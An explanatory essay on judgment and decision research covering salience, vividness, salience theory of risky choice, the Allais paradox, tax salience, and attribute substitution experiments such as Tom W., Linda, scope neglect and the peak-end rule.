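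Utility-weighted sampling also predicts little bias when the outcomes don't matter to the person. Lieder and colleagues cite the length of poems as something people predict well. The word experiments count against utility-weighted sampling as a general explanation of accessibility effects, because a student has no more at stake in "moose" than in "sled". Of the two accounts, only interference predicts a bias there. Utility-weighted sampling explains the door experiments better, because similarity alone gives no obvious reason to favour extreme outcomes.

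The door experiments cannot show whether the bias helps or harms, because the safe and risky doors paid the same on average, so neither choice was a mistake. A better test would make one door more profitable and put the most extreme outcome behind the other. Researchers could separately measure how many outcomes people have time to recall, and compare people's winnings with those of a simulated player who draws a fair sample of that size. If the bias is efficient, people should win more than the simulated player across a realistic range of such games, even if they win less in some.

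## Salience: how what stands out gains weight

Salience depends on context, as does the extremeness of an outcome in the door experiments. A shout is salient in a library but not at a football match, and a red coat stands out when most other coats are grey.

Vividness is a property of the information itself. In 1980, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross defined vivid information as emotionally interesting, concrete, rich in imagery and close in time or place. A friend's story of smashed plates and a midnight taxi is vivid no matter how many similar stories the resident has heard, but it is salient only if the other marriages they hear about are uneventful.

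### Vividness on its own

Nisbett and Ross expected vivid information to influence people more than dull information does. In 1982, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments and found little support for this. Concrete wording, photographs and film usually moved judgments no more than plain versions of the same message. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes their description of the effect as "weak if existent at all". Taylor and Thompson treated salience separately because it involves attending to one thing at the expense of others. Most vividness experiments gave each person a single message, either vivid or plain, so nothing competed for attention.

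Vividness may also take time to affect judgment. In a mock trial that Robert Reyes and colleagues ran in 1980, people read evidence about a man accused of drunk driving. In the vivid version, he knocked a bowl of green guacamole onto a white carpet, and in the plain version he knocked over a bowl. Vivid evidence made no difference to verdicts at first, but two days later people's judgments had moved towards whichever side had the vivid evidence. This suggests that vividness can influence judgment by making some of the evidence easier to recall.

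Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Vivid messages changed attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than plain ones, and intentions by 0.39. Without outliers, the effects fell to 0.17 and 0.22. The true effects may be smaller still, because they had to leave out experiments that reported null results without figures. They considered publication bias unlikely, but small studies tended to show larger effects, and the tests for bias came close to significance (p = 0.07 and 0.09).

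These experiments measured persuasion, such as whether people liked a product or planned to stop smoking, rather than how common or likely they thought something was. A 2015 meta-analysis by Simon Zebregs and colleagues comes closer to that question. They found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more than personal stories did, while stories had more effect on intentions.

People may also overestimate how persuasive vivid messages are. In two experiments from 1988, Taylor, Thompson and others found that people thought vivid messages were more persuasive, but those messages did not change their attitudes more.

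### The speaker in view

Taylor and Susan Fiske showed in 1975 that salience can affect judgment even when everyone hears the same conversation. Two people working with the experimenters talked while observers sat around them. Some observers sat behind one speaker, facing the other, and some sat at the side, where they saw both equally well. Afterwards, the observers rated how much each speaker had set the tone, chosen the topics and caused the other to behave as they did. Observers who faced one speaker gave that speaker more causal weight, while those at the side rated the two about equally.

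An observer's seat affects what they see but not who led the conversation, so if judgments differ by seat, at least some observers must have been mistaken. The experimenters also knew which speaker was salient to each observer before anyone made a judgment.

*Illusory causation* (2002) calls this kind of error robust and reports four studies of why it occurs. The results support the idea that people's point of view affects how they take in an event from the start. If so, salience does more than make some memories easier to retrieve later. The error also has practical consequences. G. Daniel Lassiter and colleagues found that people who watch a recorded police interrogation are more likely to think a confession was voluntary if the camera shows only the suspect.

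### Rare acts by a small group

Salience might also distort estimates of frequency. In 1976, David Hamilton and Robert Gifford had people read 39 statements, each about a different person, such as a man who visited a sick friend in hospital. Of the people described, 26 belonged to Group A and 13 to Group B. The ratio of desirable to undesirable acts was nine to four in both groups. Yet when participants later had to say which group had committed each undesirable act, they attributed slightly more than half to Group B, which had committed only a third.

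Hamilton and Gifford argued that an undesirable act by a member of Group B stands out because both the act and the group are rare, so people remember such acts especially well. In a second experiment, they made desirable acts the rare kind, and people associated Group B too strongly with desirable acts, so a general dislike of small groups can't explain the result. By the same logic, if few couples in the resident's town married abroad and few divorced, the resident might come to believe that marriages abroad tend to fail.

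A simpler explanation resembles the role of regression in estimates of letters and deaths. Twenty-six examples show more clearly than 13 that good acts outnumber bad ones. If people remember the statements imperfectly, their impression of the smaller group will stay closer to half good and half bad, even if no act stood out.

Another explanation is that participants notice that most people belong to Group A and that most acts are good, and conclude that the two go together. This inference doesn't require them to remember any combination of group and act. Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) found the illusion even among people who had not yet seen which acts went with which group, and so had no doubly rare cases to remember. The illusion was also stronger in people with less working memory and in people busy with a second task.

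Sanbonmatsu, Sherman and Hamilton (1987), in *Illusory Correlation in the Perception of Individuals and Groups*, varied salience directly. When they made one group stand out, people associated it more with the rare kind of behaviour, but when they made one individual stand out, people associated that person more with the common kind. Salience evidently matters in such tasks, but it doesn't always make rare acts seem more frequent. The original experiment didn't measure attention, so it is weaker evidence for salience than the seating experiment.

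### A formula for salient payoffs

Economists have applied the same idea to money. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, assume that a person choosing between two gambles pays most attention to the situations in which the two payoffs differ sharply. If one option pays x and the other pays y in a given state of the world, the salience of that state can be written as:

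salience = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + k)

The numerator makes large differences salient. The denominator makes a given difference less salient when the amounts are large, so $10 against nothing stands out more than $110 against $100. Without the positive constant k, any payoff compared with zero would have the maximum salience of 1, whether it was a cent or a million dollars.

The person then ranks the states from most to least salient. Each step down the ranking multiplies a state's weight by d, a number between 0 and 1, and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If d is 1, the person uses the true probabilities. The smaller d is, the more they focus on the most salient states.

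Suppose k is 10 and d is 0.7, and someone can choose between $20 for certain and a 1 percent chance of $2,000. Winning has a salience of 1,980/2,030 = 0.975, and getting nothing has a salience of 20/30 = 0.667. Winning stands out more, so it keeps its weight of 0.01, while the weight of getting nothing falls to 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives winning a weight of 0.01/0.703, or 1.42 percent. The gamble therefore feels worth about $28, so the person takes it.

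The table shows the same calculation for other gambles and for a smaller k. Every gamble is worth $20 on average, and the alternative is always a sure $20.

| Gamble | k | Salience of winning | Salience of getting nothing | Weight of winning | Felt value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of $2,000 | 10 | 0.975 | 0.667 | 1.42% | $28.45 |
| 80% chance of $25 | 10 | 0.091 | 0.667 | 73.7% | $18.42 |
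| 5% chance of $400 | 10 | 0.884 | 0.667 | 6.99% | $27.97 |
| 1% chance of $2,000 | 0.1 | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.70% | $14.04 |
| 5% chance of $400 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.995 | 3.55% | $14.21 |

With k at 10, the theory explains why the same person might buy a lottery ticket but refuse a fair bet with good odds. In the 80 percent gamble, $25 is barely more than $20, so the risk of getting nothing stands out.

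But some of the predictions depend on the value of k. The $2,000 prize stands out more than the zero only if k is above about 0.41. Bordalo and colleagues use 0.1 as their reference value, which predicts that people will refuse the long shot. In their data, 80 percent of participants chose a sure $20 over a 5 percent chance of $400, which rules out a k of 10, at least for people who ignore everything but salience.

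The theory did better when the researchers raised all the amounts. Participants chose between $2,100 for certain and an equivalent gamble with a 5 percent chance of $2,480 and a 95 percent chance of $2,080. This time 65 percent gambled, although they still risked only $20. In the formula, a loss of $20 hardly stands out among such large sums, while a gain of $380 still does. Someone for whom extra money quickly loses its value could make the same choices. Bordalo and colleagues reply that it would have to lose value faster than standard estimates suggest, though they acknowledge that these estimates vary widely.

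*Salience and Consumer Choice* (2013) extended the theory to ordinary products. Buyers give extra weight to whichever attribute of a product differs from the average of the available products by the largest percentage. Suppose a shop sells one wine for $10 and another that is 50% better for $20. The percentage difference is larger for price than for quality, so the buyer focuses on price and picks the cheaper bottle. A restaurant adds $40 to both prices and charges $50 and $60. The percentage difference in price is now smaller than the difference in quality, so quality stands out and the same buyer may order the better wine.

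### Making the Allais paradox disappear

The most distinctive test of salience theory uses a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Kahneman and Tversky's version has two choices:

- People can have $2,400 for certain, or a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Most take the certain $2,400.
- People can have a 34 percent chance of $2,400 or a 33 percent chance of $2,500. Most take the chance of $2,500.

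The second choice is the first with a 66 percent chance of $2,400 removed from both options. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, removing something that both options share should not change anyone's preference.

According to salience theory, the zero stands out in the first choice because the other option pays $2,400 for certain. In the second, both options can pay nothing, so winning $2,500 when the other option pays nothing stands out. In the first choice, the theory predicts that people prefer the certain $2,400 if 0.01 × 2,400 = 24 is more than d × 0.33 × 100. With d at its reference value of 0.7, the second figure is 23.1, so the theory only narrowly predicts this preference.

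This explanation assumes that people treat the two gambles as independent, as if someone drew a separate ticket for each. If one ticket settles both, there is no state in which one option pays $2,500 and the other pays nothing. Both options pay the same in the shared 66 percent, so it has no salience, and the paradox should vanish. When Bordalo and colleagues presented the choices this way, 80 percent of participants made the same choice in both versions. When they explicitly presented the gambles as independent, 35 percent switched in the predicted direction. Under prospect theory, the main rival, the presentation should make no such difference, because a gamble's value depends only on its own payoffs and probabilities.

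### Counting the columns

Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, noticed that the two presentations also look different. Experimenters usually show each state as a column in a table. The version with one shared ticket needs three columns, but the version with independent gambles needs at least four, and the extra column repeats the risky option's top prize and the safer option's zero. People may simply give more weight to a payoff they see twice, an effect called event-splitting, even though splitting a column in two doesn't change the formula's result.

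Loewenfeld and Zheng tested 296 students in Beijing. For about half, the number of columns changed along with the correlation between the payoffs, as in earlier experiments. The others always saw five columns with the same probabilities, so only the correlation changed. The table gives, in percentage points, how much more often people showed the Allais pattern when the gambles were independent, after subtracting people who showed the reverse pattern.

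| Top prize and safer prize, in experimental points | Effect of correlation alone | Further effect when the columns changed too |
|---|---|---|
| 125 and 120 | +11 | +35 |
| 95 and 76 | −1 | +26 |
| 145 and 104 | −14 | +42 |
| All three combined | −1 | +34 |

Only the first problem, a scaled-down version of the original, gave the result that salience theory predicts. The third gave a reliable result in the opposite direction. A table with five columns is harder to read than one with three, which may have hidden a small effect of correlation, but this can't explain the opposite result in the third problem.

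A second test concerned skewness, which describes whether a gamble's unusual outcome is very good or very bad. In 2020, Markus Dertwinkel-Kalt and Mats Köster asked people to choose between gambles with the same average and spread but opposite skewness. In one pair, the first gamble has a 90 percent chance of paying 120 and otherwise pays nothing, while the second has a 90 percent chance of paying 96 and otherwise pays 216. The results matched two predictions of salience theory. Many people preferred the second gamble, which the theory explains by the fact that 216 stands out, and this preference depended on which payoffs occurred together, especially when the gambles were less skewed.

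Loewenfeld and Zheng found that people like a small chance of a large prize, but they didn't find the effect of correlation that Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster had reported. In lopsided pairs like this one, people chose the gamble with the rare large prize at least nine times in ten, however the payoffs were correlated. In less lopsided pairs, with the number of columns held constant, they chose the gamble with the better unusual outcome 53 percent of the time under positive correlation and 51 percent under negative correlation. When the number of columns changed too, the figures were 56 and 42 percent, the reverse of Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's result. Event-splitting doesn't predict that either, since the repeated payoffs should have made this gamble less attractive under positive correlation. Prospect theory can also explain why people like a small chance of a large prize.

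Even a clear effect of correlation wouldn't show that attention was the cause. Regret theory also predicts that people care which payoffs occur together, because they dislike finding out that the other option would have paid more. Loewenfeld and Zheng cite a 2021 proof that, for choices between two options, the original regret theory is a special case of salience theory. They also point to a precedent from 1993, when Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden showed that event-splitting accounted for much of the earlier evidence for regret theory.

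Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, studied event-splitting in a preregistered online experiment with 400 people. They split the table column in which the safer option paid more, without changing any payoff or probability. The first split made people about 19.5 percentage points more likely to choose the safer option, a second added 6 or 7 points, and further splits added little. Moving part of the split column to the far right of the table reduced the effect by about 9 points.

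A payoff that appears twice or near the start of a table is more salient in the everyday sense. These results therefore support the general idea that prominent information gets extra weight, but weaken the specific claim that contrast between payoffs makes it prominent. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that details of presentation, even font colour, might matter, but left them out of the model.

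### Putting the tax on the price tag

Salience can also affect what people buy. In most American shops, shelf prices leave out sales tax, which the cashier adds at the till. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether shoppers take this tax into account. For three weeks in early 2006, they kept the original price tags on about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants in a Northern California supermarket, and added tags showing the price with the 7.375 percent tax included. A shopper who already allowed for the tax would have learned nothing new from the added tags.

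Average weekly sales of the tagged types of product fell by 1.30 units from the period before the experiment, while sales of other toiletries in the shop rose by 0.84, a difference of 2.14. In two similar shops without the new tags, sales of the same types of product rose by 0.06 units relative to other toiletries. The tags therefore seem to have reduced sales by 2.20 units from a base of about 29, or 7.6 percent.

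Chetty and colleagues estimated that a 1 percent rise in the price of these products reduces sales by 1.59 percent, so a 7.375 percent rise should reduce them by about 11.7 percent. The tags reduced sales by 7.6 percent, or 65 percent of that amount, which implies that shoppers normally respond to the tax only 35 percent as much as to an equal increase in the posted price.

The result is less certain than the basic significance test (p < 0.01) suggests. Chetty and colleagues repeated the analysis thousands of times using other weeks, shops and products where no tags had changed. By this stricter test, the fall was borderline for the number of items sold (p = 0.07) and significant for revenue (p = 0.04). They also acknowledge that 750 new tags might have put shoppers off in some other way.

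Their study of beer avoids the problem of the tags. American states charge an excise tax on beer, which is included in the posted price, and a sales tax, which the cashier adds. Between 1970 and 2003, a 1 percent price increase from the excise tax reduced beer consumption by about 0.87 percent, while the same increase from sales tax reduced it by about 0.20 percent. Sales tax also applies to many other products, so it raises beer's price relative to theirs by less than a tax on beer alone would. After allowing for this, Chetty and colleagues put the sales tax figure at 0.33 percent at most, still well below the excise tax figure.

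In a survey, the typical shopper correctly said whether seven out of eight products were taxed, so Chetty and colleagues concluded that people know about the tax but don't think of it in the shop. *Salience and taxation* (2012), a short response, points out that 20 percent of the shoppers surveyed wrongly thought toothpaste was untaxed. It calculates that correcting such mistakes could explain 31 percent of the fall in sales. Salience would then account for the rest, a fall of about 5 percent.

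Chetty and colleagues call the posted price more salient than the full price because shoppers can see the posted price but have to calculate the full one. The two prices differ in accessibility, like the height and total area of Kahneman's tower of blocks, so salience here doesn't mean contrast between payoffs.

### Measuring what people notice

Chetty and colleagues also checked whether the tags changed what people noticed, separately from what they bought. They showed students a photograph of the shelf and asked for the total bill for two products. With the ordinary tags, 18 percent of students came within 25 cents of the amount including tax, compared with 75 percent with the new tags. In the seating experiment, too, the researchers knew what was salient before they measured anyone's judgment.

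Salience theory is in a weaker position because Bordalo and colleagues picked the values of k and d to fit people's choices, and they don't call this a formal calibration. The theory isn't circular, since its formula gives the salience of each state before anyone chooses. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) removes some of the freedom to fit these values by setting k to 1 for all its data, though it describes this rule as only a coarse version of the theory.

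The theory also needs assumptions about what people compare. Suppose one gamble pays $1 to $6 according to the roll of a die, and another pays $2, $3, $4, $5, $6 and $1 for the same six rolls. The roll that stands out most is a six, when the first pays $6 and the second pays $1, so by the formula people should prefer the first, although the two are equally good. Bordalo and colleagues assume that people notice the gambles are equivalent and discard one before they compare payoffs. That assumption is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

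Eye-tracking could show whether people look longer at the payoffs that are salient according to the formula. In 2016, Neil Stewart, Frouke Hermens and William Matthews recorded people's eye movements during simple risky choices. The pattern of eye movements varied very little from one choice to another, which is some evidence against a theory in which changing the payoffs redirects attention. People did look more at the gamble they eventually chose. Guhling and Römeis cite two studies from 2024 in which where people looked first, and sometimes last, helped predict their choices. But people may look longer at an option because they already prefer it, so such correlations don't show that looking at a payoff gives it more weight.

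*Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* (2018) went further by manipulating attention. In its first experiment, people who spent relatively more time inspecting possible losses also gave losses more weight in their choices. In the second, directing people's attention towards either gains or losses changed how heavily losses counted. Attention can therefore affect the weight of a payoff, but because the experimenters directed it, the result doesn't show that a sharp contrast between payoffs would have the same effect.

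## Answering an easier question: attribute substitution

A shopper who budgets by the shelf price is answering an easier question than what the cashier will charge. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, argued that many errors of judgment arise this way. In what they call attribute substitution, a person tries to assess one attribute of something (the target attribute) but answers with the value of a related one that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute). When someone estimates the chance that the couple next door will divorce, the heuristic attribute may be how unhappy the couple looks.

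Attribute substitution requires a target attribute that doesn't come to mind easily, a related attribute that does, and too little checking for the person to notice the substitution. Kahneman illustrates this with a picture of two horses that are the same size on the page, though an impression of depth makes one look larger. People who have to judge the size on the page report the three-dimensional size instead. They know that a pictured horse and a real horse differ in size, but only one impression of size comes to mind. Painters and experienced photographers are better at judging the size on the page.

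The availability heuristic is one case of substitution. Someone asked what share of long-distance relationships end within a year may answer by how easily quick break-ups come to mind. The target attribute is a frequency and the heuristic attribute is ease of recall. In the representativeness heuristic, people substitute similarity for probability. Anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just considered, does not fit the definition of substitution, because the number is a possible value of the target attribute rather than a different attribute.

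### Tom W. and Linda

To test for substitution, researchers can ask one group about the target attribute and another about the suspected heuristic attribute. If people substitute, the two sets of answers should match even where they logically should differ.

Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, did this with a sketch of a graduate student called Tom W. He was intelligent but not creative, liked order, made corny puns and had little sympathy for other people. One group of 69 people ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. Another 65 estimated the percentage of first-year graduate students in each field. A third group of 114 psychology graduate students ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The table shows the average answers for six of the fields, where a rank of 1 means most similar or most likely.

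| Field | Similarity rank | Likelihood rank | Estimated share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.1 | 2.5 | 7% |
| Engineering | 2.9 | 2.6 | 9% |
| Business administration | 3.9 | 4.3 | 15% |
| Library science | 4.2 | 4.7 | 3% |
| Humanities and education | 7.2 | 7.6 | 20% |
| Social science and social work | 8.2 | 8.0 | 17% |

Across all nine fields, similarity and judged likelihood correlated at 0.97. The sketch deliberately resembled students in the smaller fields, so judged likelihood correlated negatively with the estimated shares, at −0.65. (Kahneman's lecture gives this figure for similarity and the estimated shares. The published averages imply about −0.61 for that pair, so it makes little difference.)

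More than 95 percent of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, a field with about three times as many students. That would be reasonable if the sketch were accurate and fitted computer science students at least three times as often as humanities and education students. But the psychology students had read that the sketch came from projective tests, such as interpreting inkblots, which Tom took in high school. They estimated that predictions from such tests would pick the right field 23 percent of the time. By the estimates in the table, always guessing humanities and education would be right 20 percent of the time.

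In a follow-up, people read five sketches of ninth-grade boys and ranked the fields each boy might enter. Some learned that such predictions were right about 55 percent of the time, and others 27 percent. The second group was less confident in its first choices (0.56 against 0.70), but its rankings were no closer to the sizes of the fields. Everyone then ranked the fields for Don, a student they knew nothing about. These rankings followed the sizes of the fields fairly well (a correlation of 0.74), so people knew the relevant facts but didn't use them when they had a description.

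These correlations compare group averages, so they don't prove that every student judged by similarity. But the average likelihood ranks ran from 2.5 to 8.0 on a scale of 1 to 9, which could only happen if the students largely agreed.

The evidence is weaker when the problem states the proportions. Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that some descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that they came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given description belonged to an engineer should have been (70/30)/(30/70), or about 5.4, times as high in the second group, so a 50 percent chance in the first group should have become about 84 percent in the second. The average estimates were 50 percent in the first group and 55 percent in the second. Kahneman later called this result fragile, but he considers the Tom W. result robust when people rank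 several outcomes. This contrast fits an accessibility account, because a proportion printed in the problem comes to mind more easily than one people have to think of themselves.

The best-known problem of this kind describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. One group ranked eight descriptions of her present life by similarity, and another ranked them by probability. The descriptions included "bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". The two groups' average ranks correlated at 0.99, and 85 percent of the similarity group and 89 percent of the probability group ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. That order is sensible for similarity, but it can't be right for probability, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

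Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated a version of this problem in a preregistered experiment with 1,032 people. Each person was given only one description and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit it. The average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists", a difference of half a standard deviation.

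The same people also read about James, who grew up in a bohemian family, dropped out of college and learned crafts in Asia. The error disappeared here, with an average of 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for "Republicans and artists". Kahneman had written in his lecture that there were no documented exceptions when separate groups judged the two descriptions, but this result appears to be one. A Republican artist may not seem much more like James than a Republican does, but the experiment didn't measure similarity.

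Researchers also plan a preregistered replication of the paper on Tom W., with a target of 800 participants, according to their response to reviewers, *Reply to 2nd RNR decision letter reviews #609*.

### Feeling as the easier answer

Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed that people often answer hard questions by how they feel about the subject, which they called the affect heuristic. Someone asked to judge the risks of a technology may instead report how much they dislike it. Kahneman treats this as attribute substitution, with feeling as the heuristic attribute. Feeling suits this role because nearly everything immediately evokes some liking or disliking. Kahneman considers the affect heuristic probably the most important development in heuristics research in decades, and says it may explain judgments such as what concentration of a chemical is safe and how well an industry will do.

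In a 1994 study by Kahneman and Ilana Ritov, people judged 37 public causes. They said how important each issue was, how much they would donate, whether they supported political action and how much moral satisfaction a contribution would give them. The four sets of answers ranked the causes in much the same order, as we would expect if people based them all on one feeling. But the rankings may also be similar because important causes deserve donations and political support. The study is therefore a weaker test than Tom W., where similarity and the sizes of the fields pointed in opposite directions.

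In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were high tended to judge the risks to be lower, although they had read nothing about the risks. A larger replication by Emir Efendić and colleagues mostly confirmed the pattern, except that reading about low benefits didn't change judgments of risk.

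Feeling doesn't always win, since dread was a poor guide to which cancers the Swiss students judged more deadly.

### Why averages come to mind and totals don't

Kahneman and Frederick also described a family of substitutions in which people answer a question about a whole set by thinking of its typical member. Totals, probabilities and durations are extensional attributes, which depend on every member of the set. A prototype attribute is more like an average, and it comes to mind without effort, as the average length of the lines in Kahneman's display does. In experiments from the late 1960s, Michael Posner and Steven Keele showed people many distorted versions of a shape. People later believed they had often seen the undistorted shape, which had never appeared.

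If people use an average where they need a total, two kinds of error should follow. Suppose a set has n members with positive values x₁ to xₙ:

total = x₁ + … + xₙ

average = total / n

If people judge a set by its average instead of its total, we should expect them to neglect its size, because doubling the number of members of each kind doubles the total but doesn't change the average. We should also expect them to sometimes value a set less after it gains something good, because adding a member that has some value, but less than the average, raises the total and lowers the average.

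The Linda problem produces an error of the second kind. All feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, so Linda is at least as likely to be a bank teller as a feminist bank teller, but she resembles a typical bank teller less than a typical feminist bank teller.

Kahneman considers errors of the second kind the better evidence. Nearly everyone agrees that size matters, so a large study will detect some response to size even among people who mostly go by the average.

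### Birds, colonoscopies and cold water

In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked what households would pay to keep migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average answer by a tenth. This is called scope neglect, which Kahneman attributes to people going by their feeling about a typical bird in trouble. He also found that people in Toronto would pay almost as much to clean up the lakes in one small region of Ontario as to clean up all the lakes in the province.

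The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out in 1994 that the bird survey had also described the numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so anyone who thought in percentages saw three small amounts. In a 1997 review, Richard Carson found that most surveys that tested for a response to scope detected one. Surveys therefore don't usually show complete neglect of scope, although a detectable response can still be far too small.

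When the same person judges several cases, size usually has a small, additive effect. In experiments by Charles Schreiber and Kahneman, extra seconds added about the same amount to the judged unpleasantness of loud and quiet noises. They should have added more for loud noises, because total unpleasantness should be roughly intensity multiplied by duration. Kahneman suggests that people start from an impression of the typical moment and then make a small adjustment for length.

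Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman studied how patients remember the pain of a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The patients rated their pain every minute and later judged the procedure as a whole. The procedures lasted between 4 and 66 minutes, yet the correlation between duration and overall judgment was only 0.03, a finding called duration neglect. The overall judgment had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the worst pain and the pain just before the end, a pattern called the peak-end rule. Under this rule, a short procedure that ends at its worst pain, 8, scores (8 + 8)/2 = 8. A procedure three times as long that also reaches 8 but fades to 1 scores (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5, so patients should remember it as less bad.

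Doctors don't choose the length of a colonoscopy at random, so Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the instrument in place without moving it for about a minute at the end, which was uncomfortable but not severely painful. These patients had more discomfort in total but rated the whole experience slightly less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-point scale).

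In a related experiment, 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in the same water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and more, but people apparently didn't notice this.

A 2022 meta-analysis of the peak-end rule by Balca Alaybek and colleagues found that the peak-end average correlated with later evaluations at about 0.58, and that duration mattered much less. But the average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well. People seem to remember an experience by something like its average, and the peak and the end may have no special role.

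### Broken saucers

Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked students what they would pay for dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had seven more intact pieces. Students who saw only the smaller set offered $32.69 on average, and those who saw only the larger one offered $23.25. Students who priced both together offered slightly more for the larger set.

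These prices are close to what averaging predicts. If an intact piece counts as 1 and a broken one as 0, the average piece in the larger set is worth 31/40, or 78 percent, of the average piece in the smaller set. Students offered 71 percent as much for the larger set as for the smaller one. If they had based their offers on the total number of intact pieces, they would have offered 31/24, or 129 percent, as much.

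The main result has held up. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of Hsee's studies with 403 people. Those who saw one set at a time again offered more for the smaller one. The difference was 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 in the original. When people saw both sets, their preference for the larger one was too small to distinguish from zero. John List found a similar pattern with bundles of baseball cards in a real market, so the effect isn't limited to imaginary purchases.

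Hsee explained his results differently. In his view, people who see only one option give most weight to attributes that are easy to evaluate, and an attribute is hard to evaluate if they don't know what values are normal for it. Few students know whether 31 pieces is a lot, but anyone can tell that broken saucers are bad.

His account also covers results that averaging doesn't. People offered $2.26 for 7 ounces of ice cream heaped above the rim of a 5-ounce cup, but $1.66 for 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup. This counts against averaging as a complete explanation, because the fullness of a cup isn't the average of anything in it. But fullness could be a heuristic attribute that people substitute for amount. This effect also replicated, though at less than half its original size (0.32 standard deviations against 0.74).

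People make a similar error with evidence. Suppose someone draws balls from one of two urns, one with 70 percent red balls and 30 percent white, the other with the proportions reversed. Each red ball multiplies the odds of the mostly red urn by 7/3, and each white ball divides them by 7/3. Three red balls and no white ones give odds of (7/3)³, or a probability of 93 percent. Seven red and three white give (7/3)⁴, or 97 percent. Kahneman made up these samples, but he expects from earlier experiments that people would be much more confident after the first, because it is 100 percent red and the second is only 70 percent red.

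### Objections

People may understand the questions differently from the researchers. A reader who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" may take the shorter phrase to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so in 1983 Tversky and Kahneman showed each person only one of the two. Collins reports in *Debating the conjunction fallacy* that the feminist bank teller was still ranked as more probable, with an average rank of 3.3 among five descriptions, against 4.4 for the bank teller.

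Ralph Hertwig raised another possibility, that people read "bank tellers and feminists" as covering everyone who is either. Chandrashekar and colleagues tested this by asking some participants about "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read that way. The average estimate was 19.6, about the same as with the ordinary wording. Their question also avoided the word "probability", which some people may take to mean plausibility. Misreading can't explain the cold-water choice, which involved no sentence about categories.

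Kahneman concedes that it is sometimes reasonable to interpret a question about probability as a question about something else. In a study by Tversky and Koehler, basketball fans' ratings of team strength correlated at 0.99 with their estimates of who would win. Someone could reasonably take a question about the likely winner as a question about which team is stronger. But Kahneman doesn't think educated people could have a concept of probability that is the same as similarity.

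Economists have objected that answers to surveys like the one about birds express attitudes, not prices. Someone who writes "$80" may mean that they care about birds, and might respond to the number of birds if they really had to pay. Kahneman largely agrees that the answers express attitudes. In his view, people have no price in mind, so they substitute a feeling and express it in dollars. The objection limits what the bird survey can show about real spending. It is weaker for the dinnerware, which people would buy for their own use, and doesn't apply to the colonoscopy ratings, which involved no money.

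A more serious worry is that researchers can name a substitute to explain any result. Gerd Gigerenzer complained in 1996 that heuristics such as representativeness are too vague to count as explanations. The 2002 definition makes the problem worse in one respect, because Kahneman says there is no finite list of heuristic attributes. Even asking people about their recent dates can lead them to judge their happiness by their love lives. Kahneman's best reply is the design of the Tom W. study, in which one group's similarity rankings predicted another group's probability rankings but could have failed to. The theory also rules some results out, since people who judge a set of dishes by its total value can't value it less after it gains a usable cup.

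Even a correlation of 0.99 doesn't identify the heuristic attribute, because another attribute that varies with similarity would fit equally well. Katya Tentori and collaborators argue that people who make the error with Linda are responding to how strongly her description supports the added detail that she is a feminist. *The conjunction fallacy* (2025) replies that in their experiments the well-supported details were also the ones most relevant to the conversation. To separate these accounts, researchers need descriptions for which similarity, support and relevance predict different answers, just as similarity and the number of students in each field did for the sketch of Tom W.

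## How the thoughts that come to mind shape what things are worth

Accessible thoughts can sway people's judgments even when people answer the question they were asked. People usually can't recall a figure for what an object is worth to them. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, argue that people often construct a value on the spot from whichever features they think of. Someone pricing a bus trip will offer more if they picture a tour coach with reclining chairs and a bar than if they picture a crowded city bus with hard seats and diesel fumes.

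### Changes and states

Water at 20°C feels warm to a hand that has been in much colder water and cool to one that has been in much warmer water, because people notice changes more readily than levels. Kahneman argues that people treat money the same way, thinking of the amount they might gain or lose rather than the total they would own afterwards.

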